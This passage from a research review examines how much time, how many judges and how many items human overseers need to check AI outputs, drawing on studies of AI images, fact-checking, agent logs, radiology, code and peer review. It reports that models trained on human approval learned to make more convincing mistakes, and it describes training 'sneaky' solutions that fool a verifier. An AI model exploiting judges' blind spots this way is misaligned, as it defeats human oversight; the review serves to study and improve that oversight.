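Giving people more time to make the training judgements did not obviously prevent the problem. The reward model in the first row of the table learned from people who had no time limit, while the other learned from Chatbot Arena votes, which are often quick. False approvals rose by about 24 points with both. The comparison is weak because the reward models differed in other ways, including the amount of data (8,525 judgements against 38,716).

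In a follow-up on 160 of the 250 questions, Wen and colleagues rewarded the models for correct outputs. Correctness improved, and false approvals rose far less than when the models were rewarded for approval.

The exact percentages are now mainly of historical interest, because each model had only seven billion parameters and today's leading systems would make far fewer mistakes on these tasks. The experiment can't show whether the mistakes that newer systems still make are easier or harder to catch.

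### Solutions trained to be easy to check

Rewarding a model only for correct answers can make its outputs harder to judge if training goes on long enough. In *Prover-Verifier Games Improve Legibility of LLM Outputs* (Kirchner, Chen and colleagues, 2024), OpenAI researchers trained a model from the GPT-4 family to solve school mathematics problems, rewarding it for the right final answer. Its solutions grew longer because it began to solve each problem in several ways. Later they became largely unintelligible, although the answers were still right.

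Contractors had 45 seconds to judge each solution. Before the model had this training, they could reliably tell its correct solutions from its incorrect ones, but afterwards they were noticeably slower and less accurate. The decline was greatest on problems that the model often got wrong, where an employer most needs the check.

Kirchner and colleagues then tried to train the model to write solutions that people could check. They used a second, much smaller model, the verifier, as a stand-in for a human judge. The training went in rounds:

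1. The verifier learned to predict whether a solution was correct, using a mixture of right and wrong examples.
2. The large model wrote new solutions in one of two roles. In the "helpful" role it earned rewards for correct solutions that convinced the verifier, and in the "sneaky" role for wrong solutions that convinced it.
3. A fresh verifier learned from examples that included the new sneaky solutions, and the next round began.

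A verifier that has seen many sneaky solutions is harder to fool. The researchers hoped that the helpful solutions would then have to be convincing for good reasons, such as clear steps that a weaker reader can follow.

Over successive rounds, contractors judged the helpful solutions more accurately and needed less time to judge them correctly. By the end, they could judge them about as well as the original model's solutions, even though the model had become substantially better at mathematics. The model was still less accurate than one trained only for correctness. The researchers call this gap a legibility tax, the performance developers give up to get solutions people can check.

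The main human study used 75 contractors and collected 15,983 judgements. The researchers excluded four contractors who did no better than guessing. Even if the judgements were split evenly across ten versions of the model, each version would have about 1,600, with a margin of error of roughly 2.5 points. Each contractor saw equal numbers of right and wrong solutions. They worked for at most four hours and received no feedback, which limited the effects of tiredness and practice.

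The 45-second limit was deliberately tight, and the instructions warned contractors that they might not have time to read everything. A sample task in the paper is roughly 250 words long, including the problem, and an ordinary reader covers about 180 words in 45 seconds. With so little time, training that makes solutions longer will reduce accuracy, even if every line is clear.

Contractors had to judge whether the whole solution was valid, but the researchers based the gold labels on whether the final answer was right. A contractor who rejected a garbled solution with a correct answer was marked wrong, although the rejection was arguably fair. This would exaggerate the loss of accuracy on the model trained only for correctness, because its solutions from late in training were unintelligible but mostly had correct answers.

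Training solutions to be checkable probably makes accuracy rise faster with time. Contractors reached correct verdicts sooner, and their accuracy returned to its earlier level but did not clearly exceed it. More time could probably have recovered only part of the accuracy lost by training only for correctness, because it would help with a long solution but not with one that makes no sense. Nobody gave contractors several minutes, so it is unknown how much of the loss would disappear.

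An earlier pilot tested whether the sneaky solutions also fooled people. Contractors caught most of them, but their accuracy fell over the rounds. This is weak evidence, because only ten contractors took part and they saw the rounds in order over about a month. The researchers suspect that practice or tiredness affected the results. Tiredness is the greater concern, because practice should have raised accuracy.

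### Help that makes judging slower

In the largest of these studies, every kind of AI assistance made judging slower. Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025), in *Human-AI Complementarity*, asked online workers to check the accuracy of single sentences written by Google's Gemini. The workers had no time limit per sentence, were paid by the hour and were told to put quality before quantity.

The AI assistant searched the web, picked out quotations, reasoned about each claim and gave a verdict. Working alone, it was right on 87.7% of the 1,918 sentences, compared with 75.1% for the average unaided worker. It was much less accurate on the 280 sentences where its confidence was 62% or lower. The researchers concentrated on these sentences because people could still do better than the AI on them.

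Different groups of about 72 workers saw different parts of the assistant's output.

| Help shown | Accuracy on hard sentences | When the AI's verdict was right | When the AI's verdict was wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 67.3% | 71.3% | 61.5% |
| Search results and selected quotations | 73.3% | 79.3% | 64.0% |
| Quotations, reasoning and verdict | 69.8% | 86% | about 45% |

(The 45% follows from the other figures in its row and the AI's 60.5% accuracy on these sentences.)

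The quotations raised accuracy by six points, which is unlikely to be due to chance (p = 0.023). Adding the AI's reasoning and verdict made workers more accurate when the AI was right and much less accurate when it was wrong, and the two effects nearly cancelled out.

The extra time doesn't explain the gain from the quotations. Workers who saw only the search results took longer than any other group but were right just 68.7% of the time, hardly better than with no help. Jain and colleagues also offered some workers double pay if at least 80% of their verdicts were right. The bonus seemed to slow people down, but unaided accuracy only rose from 67.3% to 68.9%, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The bonus group did better on sentences the AI got wrong (67.1%, against 61.4%), though that result is borderline.

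Unaided workers therefore seem to have been near their plateau on the hard sentences, and the quotations probably raised that plateau. The inference would be stronger if the researchers had assigned judging times, because workers with quotations may have used their extra minutes differently from workers trying to earn a bonus.

When Jain and colleagues reran the experiment with the same pool of workers, who by then had more practice, the quotations no longer made a detectable difference. Unaided accuracy on the hard sentences had risen to 74.1%, and workers who saw everything, including the AI's confidence, did worse (70.0%) than those with no help. Perhaps the practised workers could find good evidence on their own, so the assistant added little.

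Practice may not fully explain the improvement. In the first round, unaided workers completed about 25 sentences an hour, or 2.4 minutes per sentence. In the later round, four groups averaged 13 an hour, or 4.6 minutes per sentence. Three of those groups had assistance, which slows people down, so the average doesn't show how long the unaided group took. If that group also slowed down, some of the gain came from extra time.

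The study got its best result by letting the AI decide the sentences it was confident about and taking a majority vote of people's verdicts on the hard ones. This combination was right on 89.3% of all sentences when the people were unaided and 91.3% when they saw quotations. Here too, practice may explain some of the two-point difference, because the group with quotations was open to everyone who had taken part before, while the unaided verdicts came from the first round.

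One group saw two full sets of reasoning from the AI, one arguing that the sentence was accurate and the other that it was not. This resembles a debate, which some researchers hope will help people judge AI systems that know more than they do. This group had the lowest accuracy on the hard sentences (64.9%), though not significantly lower than the group with no help. They had twice as much text to read as any other group, and Jain and colleagues suspect that many gave up on it. Arguments for both answers didn't help the judges in Parrish and colleagues' experiments either.

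Debate was more helpful in an experiment by Michael and colleagues (2023), which Kirchner and colleagues cite. Human judges did better with a debate than with a single adviser, who argued for the right answer half the time and the wrong one the other half. Jain and colleagues conclude from the published evidence that debate helps only when the debaters know something the judge doesn't, such as the contents of a text the judge can't see. The workers in their own experiment could look up the facts themselves.

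### Confidence without accuracy

AI agents carry out tasks such as finding prices on the web and leave a long record of their steps and screenshots. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) tested ways of making these records easier to check. In the first study, twelve employees of a large technology company used an agent to work out how much a family would save with annual passes to an aquarium. Ten of the twelve final results were wrong. In six cases the agent could not find the youth price and estimated it, and only three people noticed.

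The researchers then designed three kinds of summary and asked twelve people to use them to judge finished tasks. The summaries were a flowchart of the agent's steps, a short written account that linked its claims to screenshots, and a checklist of what the task required and what the agent had assumed. There was no time limit for each task.

| Summary | Accuracy | Errors caught | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|
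| Flowchart | 57% | 39% | 391 s |
| Linked account | 63% | 52% | 390 s |
| Checklist | 77% | 65% | 525 s |

The checklist was the most accurate design and also the slowest. People who had it went back to the agent's full record eight times, compared with four for the flowchart and two for the linked account, so some of its advantage may come from the extra reading. The 26-point gap between the best and worst designs could be chance, because there were only about 23 verdicts on wrong results per design. Each design also had its own three tasks, which may have differed in difficulty.

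People often approved a wrong result because the agent's approach seemed sensible. The flowchart contributed to this because it showed a reasonable plan but didn't show that the agent had carried out one step badly.

For the third study, Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues added the checklist to the full record and linked each item to the screenshots and text behind it. Twelve new people judged four results with the ordinary record and four with the new interface. Half the results in each set were wrong. A timer turned red after five minutes, but people could take longer.

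| | Ordinary record | New interface |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 72.9% | 77.1% |
| Wrong results caught | 13 of 24 | 13 of 24 |
| Correct results approved | 22 of 24 | 24 of 24 |
| Average time per result | 233 s | 221 s |
| Average time when catching an error | 271 s | 230 s |
| Confidence when missing an error (1 to 7) | 3.6 | 4.8 |

The counts in the second and third rows are calculated from the averages in the paper. By these counts, the four-point gain in accuracy came from two correct results that people no longer rejected. The false approval rate was 46% with both interfaces.

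People caught errors 41 seconds faster with the new interface, which may be a small example of accuracy rising faster with time. But there were few judgements and the 95% confidence interval includes zero, so the difference could be chance. The increase in people's confidence when they missed errors is slightly better supported, since its interval just excludes zero. On this evidence, the new interface mostly made people more confident without making them more accurate.

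The checklist may be partly responsible. The researchers wrote its entries by hand from the agent's account, so if the agent wrongly claimed to have met a requirement, the judge saw a green tick next to that requirement. People also tended to check what was easy to verify, such as sums or whether a screenshot matched the text beside it, and missed errors elsewhere. The freelancers similarly grew surer of wrong answers while researching them.

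This extra confidence probably matters more at work than it did in the experiment. Many participants used the browser to redo the agent's task themselves, and Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues think this may have narrowed the gap between the two interfaces. Several participants said they would not go to that trouble in everyday use, especially when little was at stake. People who stop checking once a result seems right will stop earlier with an interface that makes wrong results seem right, so they may catch fewer errors than with the ordinary record.

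## Evidence from checking human work: peer review, code inspection, X-rays and test questions

Few experiments on AI outputs have given judges more than ten minutes per item. Doctors, programmers and scientists often spend longer checking scans, code and research papers, and researchers have sometimes recorded how long they took and what they missed. Most measurements of reviews lasting an hour or more come from these studies, though the researchers rarely controlled the time.

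These results may make AI outputs look easier to check than they are. Wen and colleagues found that a model trained on human approval can learn to make more convincing mistakes, whereas a radiologist missing one tumour doesn't make later tumours harder to spot.

### X-rays and scans

In the closest counterpart to the experiments on AI images, *Lung lesions* (1988), Oestmann, Greene and colleagues showed four observers chest X-rays of 40 people with obvious lung cancers, 40 with subtle ones and 40 healthy people, for 0.25, 1 or 4 seconds or for unlimited time. They compared the share of cancers found across viewing times, measured at the point where observers also suspected cancer in 20% of the healthy people, so guessing would score 20%.

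| Viewing time | Subtle cancers found | Obvious cancers found |
|---|---|---|
| 0.25 s | 30% | 70% |
| No limit | 74% | 98% |

Observers detected considerably fewer cancers on X-rays when they had less than 4 seconds to look. With unlimited time, they found subtle cancers only slightly more often than they found obvious ones in a quarter of a second. They missed 26% of subtle cancers even without a time limit, which is the false approval rate if a missed cancer counts as a wrong output that a judge accepts.

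The curve resembles the one for AI images, with a fast first impression, then a slower search, and accuracy that levels off below 100%. The percentages are rough because there were only four observers, but the large difference between subtle and obvious cancers suggests that the level accuracy reaches depends heavily on how visible the flaw is.

In a pilot study published in 2015, five radiologists each read 12 CT scans of the abdomen and pelvis at their normal speed and 12 others, of similar complexity, at twice that speed. The researchers assigned the scans at random. The radiologists made 6 major misses in 60 cases at normal speed (10%) and 16 in 60 at double speed (27%), and four of the five did worse when they hurried.

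The difference is unlikely to be due to chance (p = 0.032), but with 60 cases at each speed, the true increase could be anywhere from about 3 to 30 percentage points. The radiologists were also working at an unfamiliar pace, and people who always read fast might do better. According to Radiology Business' *Do faster radiologists make more mistakes?*, Muroff and Berlin found that many studies of this question rely on a few radiologists reading a limited number of scans.

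The experiment tested only two reading speeds, so it can't show whether reading more slowly than normal would help. Halving the reading time multiplied the misses by 2.7. If adding half of the normal time divided them by the same factor, misses would fall from 10% to under 4%. But if misses have already levelled off at 10%, the extra time would make no difference.

Records of everyday work also don't settle whether extra time improves accuracy. AuntMinnieEurope's *Does reporting speed matter when it comes to errors?* describes a comparison of scans that radiologists had reported wrongly with scans they had reported correctly. The wrongly reported CT scans took an average of 25.8 minutes, and the correctly reported ones took 25.0. If each group had 27 scans, the margin of error is about 9 minutes either way, so the comparison could have missed a large effect. The radiologists also chose their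 own pace, so they may have spent longer on harder scans, which could hide any benefit of extra time.

Mammograms show more clearly how the verdict can influence the time spent. Radiologists spent longer on images that had significant findings or that left them unsure, according to Diagnostic Imaging, a trade publication. If the reported figures of 1.12 and 1.42 are ratios, each extra minute was associated with about a 12% higher probability of correctly flagging a cancer and, among the most confident radiologists, a 42% higher risk of flagging a healthy patient. People who see something suspicious keep looking, so a long reading is partly a sign that the radiologist is about to flag a cancer, correctly or not.

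### Code inspection

Programmers measure the speed of a review in lines of code per hour. At 200 lines an hour, a reviewer spends 18 seconds on each line, or an hour and a half on 300 lines.

Kemerer and Paulk (2009), in *The Impact of Design and Code Reviews on Software Quality*, analysed two sets of 371 and 246 programs whose developers had followed the Personal Software Process, a training method that requires them to review their own designs and code and keep records of their work. Review speed was a significant factor in how many defects the developers removed, even after Kemerer and Paulk allowed for differences in ability. Developers who reviewed at the recommended rate of 200 lines an hour or less found nearly two-thirds of the defects in designs and more than half of those in code.

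This is some of the best evidence that time per line matters in reviews of this length, but the developers set their own speed. Controlling for ability doesn't account for motivation, since a developer may read more slowly on days when they are also more attentive.

The developers were also checking their own work, so they knew what each line was meant to do, but they could easily repeat the misunderstanding that caused the bug. Someone checking AI-written code is more like an outside reviewer, who first has to work out what each line is meant to do, and probably needs longer per line.

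*An Experiment to Assess the Cost-Benefits of Code Inspections* (Porter, Siy and colleagues, 1997) reports on 88 inspections over 18 months at Lucent Technologies, a telephone equipment maker. Developers there were writing a compiler, a program that translates source code into machine instructions. Porter and colleagues randomly assigned inspection procedures to pieces of this code that averaged about 300 lines. The procedures varied in the number of reviewers (one, two or four), the number of separate inspection sessions (one or two), and whether the author had to repair the known defects before the second session. The reviewers first read the code alone and then met to compare notes.

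Two reviewers found more defects than one did, but four found no more than two did. Splitting the same number of reviewers across two sessions was no better than holding one session. Repairing the code between sessions did not help reviewers find more defects either, and with two-person teams it raised the median wait for the final meeting from about 10 working days to 20. The 20-day figure is rough because Porter and colleagues stopped using that procedure after four inspections.

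The extra ten days were mostly waiting. The median inspection took about 22 person-hours per thousand lines, or less than seven for a typical piece of code, and neither a second session nor repairs between sessions increased that. The more formal procedure therefore took more days without giving anyone more time to read, so the result does not show that spending longer on an inspection is useless. Porter and colleagues did not vary the reading time, which the company generally limited to two hours for 300 lines.

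The comparison between two and four reviewers is better evidence on effort, because the larger teams spent significantly more hours. Even so, the experiment could have missed a worthwhile gain. At the median rate of 12 known defects per thousand lines, a 300-line piece had about 3.6. With 26 two-person and 13 four-person inspections, chance alone gives the difference in defects found a margin of error of about 1.3 either way, more than a third of the known defects. The real margin is wider because some pieces of code have more bugs than others. Porter and colleagues later reported large unexplained variation in these data in *Understanding the Sources of Variation in Software Inspections* (1997).

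The reviewers also rarely found the same defects. In a typical inspection, no defect was on more than one reviewer's list before the meeting. If two reviewers had each found half of the defects independently, a third of all the defects they listed would have been on both lists. An overlap near zero suggests that each reviewer found only a small share and that many defects were still in the code. Larger teams should then have found more, and it is unclear why they didn't. Porter and colleagues suspect that bigger meetings dismissed more of the reported problems, perhaps including real ones.

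Reviewers spent much of their effort on things that could not make the program fail. Of the issues recorded at the meetings, 60% concerned style or readability, 22% needed no change, and 18% were true defects. This could reduce how much extra time improves accuracy, because a reviewer who spends a second hour on variable names will find no more bugs.

AI tools can take up reviewers' time as well. *AI-Assisted Fixes to Code Review Comments at Scale* (Maddila, Ghorbani and colleagues, 2025) describes a randomised trial at Meta in which some reviewers saw AI-written fixes for problems people had pointed out. Their reviews took over 5% longer because they stopped to check the fixes. The delay disappeared when Meta showed the fixes only to the code's author. Maddila and colleagues designed the trial to detect delays, so it doesn't show whether the slower reviewers caught more defects.

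### Peer review

Scientists who review papers for journals commonly spend hours on each one, though about 30% of those in one survey reported spending two hours or less. Reading takes up a good part of that time. The 82 papers from *Nature* and its sister journals in Kim, Yoon and colleagues (2026), *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers*, averaged 8,820 words. At 240 words a minute, a paper of that length takes 37 minutes to read, not counting supplementary files or code.

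It is hard to tell from existing records whether spending more time on a review makes it better. In a study of one medical journal, reviewers who spent more time tended to write better reviews, but the link was no longer significant after adjusting for other reviewer characteristics. Good reviewers tended to be young, to work at strong institutions and to be known to the editors. As with code, the reviewers chose how long to spend. People also score the reviews, and they may give a long, thorough-looking review a high score even if it misses the paper's main mistake.

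Planting errors avoids that problem because the researcher knows what there is to find. *Reviewing journal articles*, a post on the blog Pannell Discussions, quotes an account of such a test at the *British Medical Journal*. The editors inserted eight errors into a 600-word paper and sent it to about 300 reviewers. The median reviewer found two, and 20% found none.

A 600-word paper takes two and a half minutes to read, so reviewers could have read it several times in 15 minutes. Lack of reading time is therefore unlikely to explain why they missed six errors. They may not have recognised the errors, or they may have stopped once they had enough to justify a verdict. Planting errors also works for AI outputs, and Rastogi and colleagues used a version of this method, though planted errors can be easier or harder to spot than natural ones.

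Reviewers of the same paper also tend to raise different points. Kim and colleagues asked 45 scientists to rate 2,960 separate criticisms from reviews written by people and by AI systems. Two human reviewers' criticisms overlapped by only 3% on one measure, and on another, one human reviewer raised about 26% of the points that another had raised. This suggests that a single reviewer, however long they take, covers only some of the points worth raising.

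About a quarter of the AI reviewers' criticisms were not similar to any made by the human reviewers. On a combined measure of correctness, significance and evidence, GPT-5.2 scored 60.0%, against 48.2% for the best-rated human reviewer of each paper. The AI reviewers could search a paper's code and supplementary files, which people often skip when they are short of time. A human reviewer with several more hours might have found some of the same problems. The AI reviewers also made more incorrect criticisms than the best human reviewer. Their criticisms overlapped with each other more than people's did (21%, against 3%), so a second AI checker would probably add less than the first.

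The scientists spent 469 hours on their ratings, or about nine and a half minutes per criticism. They were judging AI output themselves, and their accuracy is unknown because there are no gold labels to check their ratings against.

### Which studies controlled the time

Only the two radiology experiments set the reading speed. None of the studies that cover an hour or more did.

| Work | Time | Who set it | Effect of more time or effort |
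|---|---|---|---|
| Chest X-rays (Oestmann and colleagues) | 0.25 s to no limit | Researchers | Steep gains below 4 s, with a lower plateau for subtle cancers |
| CT scans | Normal or double speed | Researchers, who assigned scans at random | Fewer major misses at normal speed |
| Developers' own code (Kemerer and Paulk) | Around 200 lines an hour | Developers | Slower reviews removed more defects |
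| Code inspections (Porter and colleagues) | Under 7 person-hours per piece | Reviewers, with team size and procedure randomised | No detectable gain beyond two reviewers |
| Journal papers | Often hours | Reviewers | Longer reviews better, but not clearly because of the time |

The last three rows therefore can't show the shape of a curve, such as whether a second hour helps half as much as the first or hardly at all.

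In a long review, unlike a glance at an X-ray, the reviewer also doesn't know how many errors there are. The clue-search formula from the first section extends to this case if each error has its own average search time. In an invented example, a paper contains eight errors, two that take an average of 10 minutes each to find and six that take an average of 10 hours each.

| Time spent | Average number of errors found |
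|---|---|
| 10 minutes | 1.4 |
| 30 minutes | 2.2 |
| 1 hour | 2.6 |
| 2 hours | 3.1 |
| 10 hours | 5.8 |

In the second hour, the reviewer finds only half an error on average. About five errors remain, though the reviewer would reasonably feel finished and a researcher with a modest sample would report a plateau. The apparent plateau arises because reviewers find easy errors quickly and hard ones slowly. With enough time, the reviewer in this example would find the rest, but nobody would pay for that many hours. Extra hours won't help with errors the reviewer lacks the knowledge to recognise.

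### Test questions for AI systems

Developers test AI systems on large sets of questions with supplied answers, called gold labels. Experts check these answers before a test is released, usually under some time pressure, so the labels also depend on human judgment.

Humanity's Last Exam is a set of 2,500 doctoral-level questions. Experts wrote the questions, and the organisers accepted only those that leading AI models had failed. Several graduate-level reviewers then gave feedback, and an organiser and an expert reviewer approved the result. According to Ríos (2025), reviewers were told to spend no more than five minutes checking the writer's explanation of each answer.

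FutureHouse, a laboratory that builds AI tools for science, later audited the 321 text-only chemistry and biology questions, using independent experts and its own AI agent that searches scientific papers. Ríos reports that published research directly contradicted about 30% of the official answers and supported about 50%, while the remaining 20% depended on interpretation. Scale AI, one of the exam's creators, did its own check and estimated the error rate at 18%.

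These rates don't show what share of the wrong answers the five-minute reviewers let through, because the selection rule would have raised the proportion of wrong answers in the pool they reviewed. In an invented example, experts submit 1,000 questions, of which 100 have wrong official answers. AI models answer 70% of the 900 sound questions correctly, so the organisers discard 630 of them. The models almost never give the same wrong answer as the writer, so all 100 flawed questions survive. The reviewers then receive 370 questions, of which 27% are flawed, compared with 10% of the submissions. To bring the rate in the finished test below 5%, they would have to reject 86 of the 100 flawed questions without losing any sound ones.

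Five minutes seems very short for checking an answer in Humanity's Last Exam. The Decoder's *Nearly 29 percent of "Humanity's Last Exam" chemistry/biology answers are wrong* reports that experts spent only a few minutes per question and that the organisers did not require a full accuracy check. But it is uncertain how much a longer limit alone would have helped. The freelancers in Recchia and colleagues' study still made many mistakes after 20 minutes of online research. Unlike the exam's reviewers, they were not specialists, but they also had easier questions.

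The auditors probably had more time than the first reviewers, and their agent could search the literature for evidence against an answer, which a person can barely begin to do in five minutes. The first reviewers checked whether the writer's explanation held up, and a reader who starts from a plausible explanation may accept it. The auditors instead looked for published evidence for or against the answer. Because the time, tools and method all changed at once, the 30% can't be divided into errors that more time would have exposed and errors that only the search tool exposed.

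An AI checker that searches papers can't catch a wrong answer on a point that nobody has published on, and it may report a conflict with a paper that studied slightly different conditions. The gap between FutureHouse's 30% and Scale AI's 18% shows that careful checkers still disagree about which answers are wrong. On the one in five questions that depend on interpretation, checkers might not agree on a gold label even with more time.

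## What a larger judging budget buys: more time, more judges or more items

An employer with more money for judging can give judges more time per item, assign more judges to each item, or have more items judged. Few studies have compared these options for the same budget. Much of this section therefore relies on calculations from the accuracies that Kamali and colleagues measured for viewing times of 1 to 20 seconds. The results illustrate the trade-offs but would differ for other tasks, especially reviews that take minutes or hours.

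### What a more accurate label is worth

Suppose a developer wants to know whether model A gives better answers than model B. A's answer really is better on a share p of the questions, and judges pick the better answer with probability a, whichever model wrote it. Judges will then choose A's answer on this share of the questions:

p·a + (1 − p)(1 − a) = ½ + (2a − 1)(p − ½)

Judges' mistakes multiply A's lead over 50% by 2a − 1, where a is the judges' accuracy. This factor is 1 for perfect judges and 0 for guessers. Detecting a lead half as large takes four times as many labels, so the number of labels needed is proportional to 1/(2a − 1)².

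If A is better on 60% of the questions, the developer would need about 200 labels from perfect judges to detect this, under the usual statistical conventions. Judges who are right 72% of the time, like Kamali's after 1 second, would favor A in only 54.4% of their labels, and the developer would need about 1,010. Judges who are right 82% of the time, the accuracy on AI images after 20 seconds, would favor A in 56.4%, and the developer would need about 480, so each 20-second label would replace about 2.1 one-second labels.

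Labels quickly become less informative as accuracy approaches chance. It takes 41 labels from a judge who is right 55% of the time to match one from a judge who is right 82% of the time. Very short limits are therefore a poor use of a judging budget on tasks where judges have barely read the material when the time runs out.

The rule assumes that judges' mistakes are independent and don't favour either model. If judges like longer answers and model B writes longer ones, extra labels only make the developer more certain of the wrong result. Training that exploits judges' errors can even push accuracy below 50%. The formula still gives 40% accuracy the same value as 60%, because it squares the distance from 50%.

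### When slow judging pays

The slow label takes 20 times as long and is worth 2.1 quick ones, so on viewing time alone the quick one is far better value. But judges also spend time loading each item, reading the question and entering a verdict. If this overhead is h seconds per item, slow judging is cheaper when

20 + h < 2.12 × (1 + h)

which requires h to exceed about 16 seconds. The table shows the paid time needed to detect the 60% preference in the example above. The last column compares all four of Kamali's time limits.

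| Overhead per item | Total time at 1 s | Total time at 20 s | Cheapest limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 s | 0.3 hours | 2.7 hours | 1 s |
| 5 s | 1.7 hours | 3.3 hours | 1 s |
| 10 s | 3.1 hours | 4.0 hours | 5 s |
| 16 s | 4.8 hours | 4.8 hours | 5 s or 10 s |
| 30 s | 8.7 hours | 6.7 hours | 10 s |
| 90 s | 25.6 hours | 14.6 hours | 20 s |

At the break-even point, an intermediate limit is better than either extreme. With 16 seconds of overhead, judges given 5 seconds per item would finish in 3.9 hours. The 20-second limit takes the least total time of the four only when the overhead exceeds about a minute.

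These figures slightly overstate the benefit of slow judging, because accuracy on photographs levelled off at about 77%. With equal numbers of photographs and AI images, a 20-second label is worth 1.8 quick ones, and the break-even overhead rises to 23 seconds.

The same reasoning gives a best judging time for any curve that follows the exponential formula from the first section and starts at 50%. Let x be the judging time after t0, measured in units of τ, and let H be the overhead plus t0 in the same units. The value of a label per second of pay is highest when

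eˣ = 1 + 2x + 2H

The best judging time does not depend on the height of the plateau. With no overhead and no reading time, x is 1.26, and the judge should stop after covering 72% of the distance from guessing to the plateau. In the first section's invented example, judges read for 2 seconds, τ is 10 seconds and the plateau is 80%. If each item also carries 10 seconds of overhead, the best judging time is 22 seconds, which gives 76% accuracy. An employer who needs only an average over many items should usually stop judges well short of the plateau.

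### More judges on the same item

Sometimes an employer needs the right verdict on each item, for example to decide which images to publish. One option is to take a majority vote. If three judges are each right 72% of the time and make their mistakes independently, the majority is right with probability

0.72³ + 3 × 0.72² × 0.28 = 0.81

Three quick judges together are nearly as accurate as one judge with 20 seconds. They take less total time if the overhead per judge is below 8.5 seconds, because each of them adds that overhead.

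It is a strong assumption that judges err independently, since people tend to misjudge the same items. In a second illustration, a fifth of the items are misleading. Judges are right 35% of the time on those items and 81.25% of the time on the rest, so their average accuracy is still 72%.

| Judges voting | Independent mistakes | A fifth of items misleading |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 72.0% | 72.0% |
| 3 | 80.9% | 78.3% |
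| 5 | 86.2% | 80.8% |
| 11 | 94.2% | 82.3% |
| 101 | over 99.9% | 80.0% |

With misleading items, accuracy peaks at about 82% with 11 judges, then falls to 80% as more judges are added. It falls because small groups sometimes get a misleading item right by luck, which large crowds hardly ever do. No number of quick judges does noticeably better than one judge with 20 seconds, and a very large crowd does worse.

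Most people plausibly misjudge about a fifth of AI images. On the reading of Kamali's data suggested earlier, about 21% of the fakes were misclassified by most people after 1 second, and 8% after 20 seconds. Extra judges make the majority view clearer, but extra time can change it. The majority vote of a huge crowd would therefore be right on 79% of the fakes after 1 second and 92% after 20 seconds.

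Majority voting wastes labels when the employer needs only an average. By the 1/(2a − 1)² rule, three quick labels on one item, combined by vote, give a third less information about that average than one quick label on each of three items.

### Labels in a tenth of a second

Krishna, Hata and colleagues (2016) tested very fast judging in *Embracing Error to Enable Rapid Crowdsourcing*. Crowd workers watched streams of 100 images, each shown for a tenth of a second, and pressed the space bar whenever they saw a target such as a dog. In the instructions, the researchers told workers that they expected them to miss some.

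In tests, people pressed the key an average of 0.38 seconds after the image appeared, by which time several more images had gone past. To work out which image each press referred to, the researchers showed every worker the images in a different random order and treated each press as evidence for the images on screen about 0.4 seconds earlier. An image that did show a dog collected evidence from many workers, while the images around it changed from one worker to the next.

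Five quick workers and three workers going at their own pace both reached 97% precision (the share of flagged images that contained the target). The quick group viewed each image for half a second in total, compared with 5.1 seconds for the self-paced group, but its recall (the share of targets found) was 81%, against 96%. Ten quick workers also reached 96% recall, in about a fifth of the self-paced group's time.

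The method works partly because workers read the question once per hundred images and press a key only for the targets, which removes nearly all the overhead. Krishna and colleagues count only viewing time, though, and a countdown of a few seconds before each ten-second stream would somewhat reduce the time saved.

The method is less promising for finding flaws in AI outputs. When workers had to press the key for the rare image without a dog, recall fell to 31%. Krishna and colleagues had to show each image for half a second to bring recall back to 90%, and the method was then only twice as fast as ordinary labelling. People have to search the whole image to see that something is missing, just as they do to check that an AI image has no mistakes.

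The correction also deals better with late key presses than with errors that workers share. Of the images that quick workers missed, 72% were unusual examples of their category. On harder targets, such as people eating breakfast, some workers responded to bowls of cereal and others to eggs, so combining their responses helped.

The researchers also tested articles averaging 105 words. Two workers with 2 seconds each nearly matched the precision of three workers who took about 14 seconds each (95% against 96%), but they found 81% of the relevant articles instead of 94%. This is a good trade for someone collecting examples from an endless supply, but someone who has to find every faulty article would save money and miss more of them.

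### More items or more opinions per item

How many people should label each item depends on what the labels are for. *Forest vs Tree* (Pandita, Korn and colleagues, 2025) simulated thousands of comparisons between two AI models, one that answered as people do and one that gave noisier answers, to find the smallest budget that would reveal the difference. The budgets ranged from 100 to 50,000 labels, with between 1 and 500 labels per item. The simulated answers were based on five sets of human ratings, most of them about subjective matters such as whether a comment is toxic.

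In simulations that scored each model by whether its most common answer matched people's most common answer, one or two labels per item usually worked best. With 2,500 labels in total on toxic comments, the better model came out ahead in 86% of simulations with one label per comment, 70% with five and 41% with 100. At 100 labels per comment, 2,500 labels cover only 25 comments. Taking the most common of many answers also hides the noise that made the worse model worse.

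The result reversed when they scored how closely each model's spread of answers matched the spread among people. For toxic comments, a budget of 1,000 labels worked best with 120 labels per comment. That covers only about eight comments, which few developers would accept as a test of a model.

In *Building better AI benchmarks*, a summary of the work for a general audience, Korn and Welty (2026) say that the usual three to five raters per item is often too few, that reliable results often need more than ten, and that about 1,000 labels can be enough. That advice is for developers who want to capture the range of opinion. Korn and Welty also recommend more items for matching the majority answer, which took 2,500 labels in the simulations for two of the five sets of ratings.

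Other studies split in a similar way. *Finding Replicable Human Evaluations via Stable Ranking Probability* (2024) found that rating documents once each gave more stable results than rating half as many documents twice. In *How Many Ratings per Item are Necessary for Reliable Significance Testing?* (2024), collecting as many as 100 responses per item could make results more reproducible for the same total number of responses. When an output is either right or wrong, the evidence favours more items with one judge each.

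All these budgets may be too small. *Improving Reproducibility in Evaluation through Multi-Level Annotator Modeling* (2026) found that larger budgets are needed when the analysis accounts for differences between individual raters. Pandita and colleagues have not checked their recommendations on newly collected labels, and their simulation treats people's answers as the truth, so an error that people share would count as correct. The simulation also leaves out judging time, so it can't be used to tell whether 1,000 one-minute labels are better than 500 two-minute ones.

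### How long to check one output

*Counting the Bandages* (Lijo, 2026) models how long a worker should check an AI draft before using it. The draft contains an error with probability q. As in the first section's clue search, a worker who checks for V minutes finds the error, if there is one, with probability 1 − e^(−V/κ), where κ (kappa) is the average search time. Repairing an error takes R minutes, and an error that gets through takes up c minutes later, usually of someone else's time.

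The worker should keep checking as long as another minute saves more than a minute. After V minutes, the chance of finding an error in the next minute is roughly q·e^(−V/κ)/κ, and finding one saves c − R minutes. Setting the product equal to 1 gives the best checking time:

V = κ·ln(q/q†), where q† = κ/(c − R)

If q is below q†, checking isn't worth the time. In Lijo's example, an error takes 5 minutes to find on average, 10 minutes to fix once found and 600 minutes to fix if missed, so q† is about 0.85%. The table shows what this implies for different AI systems.

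| AI's error rate | Best checking time | False approval rate | Drafts that go out wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
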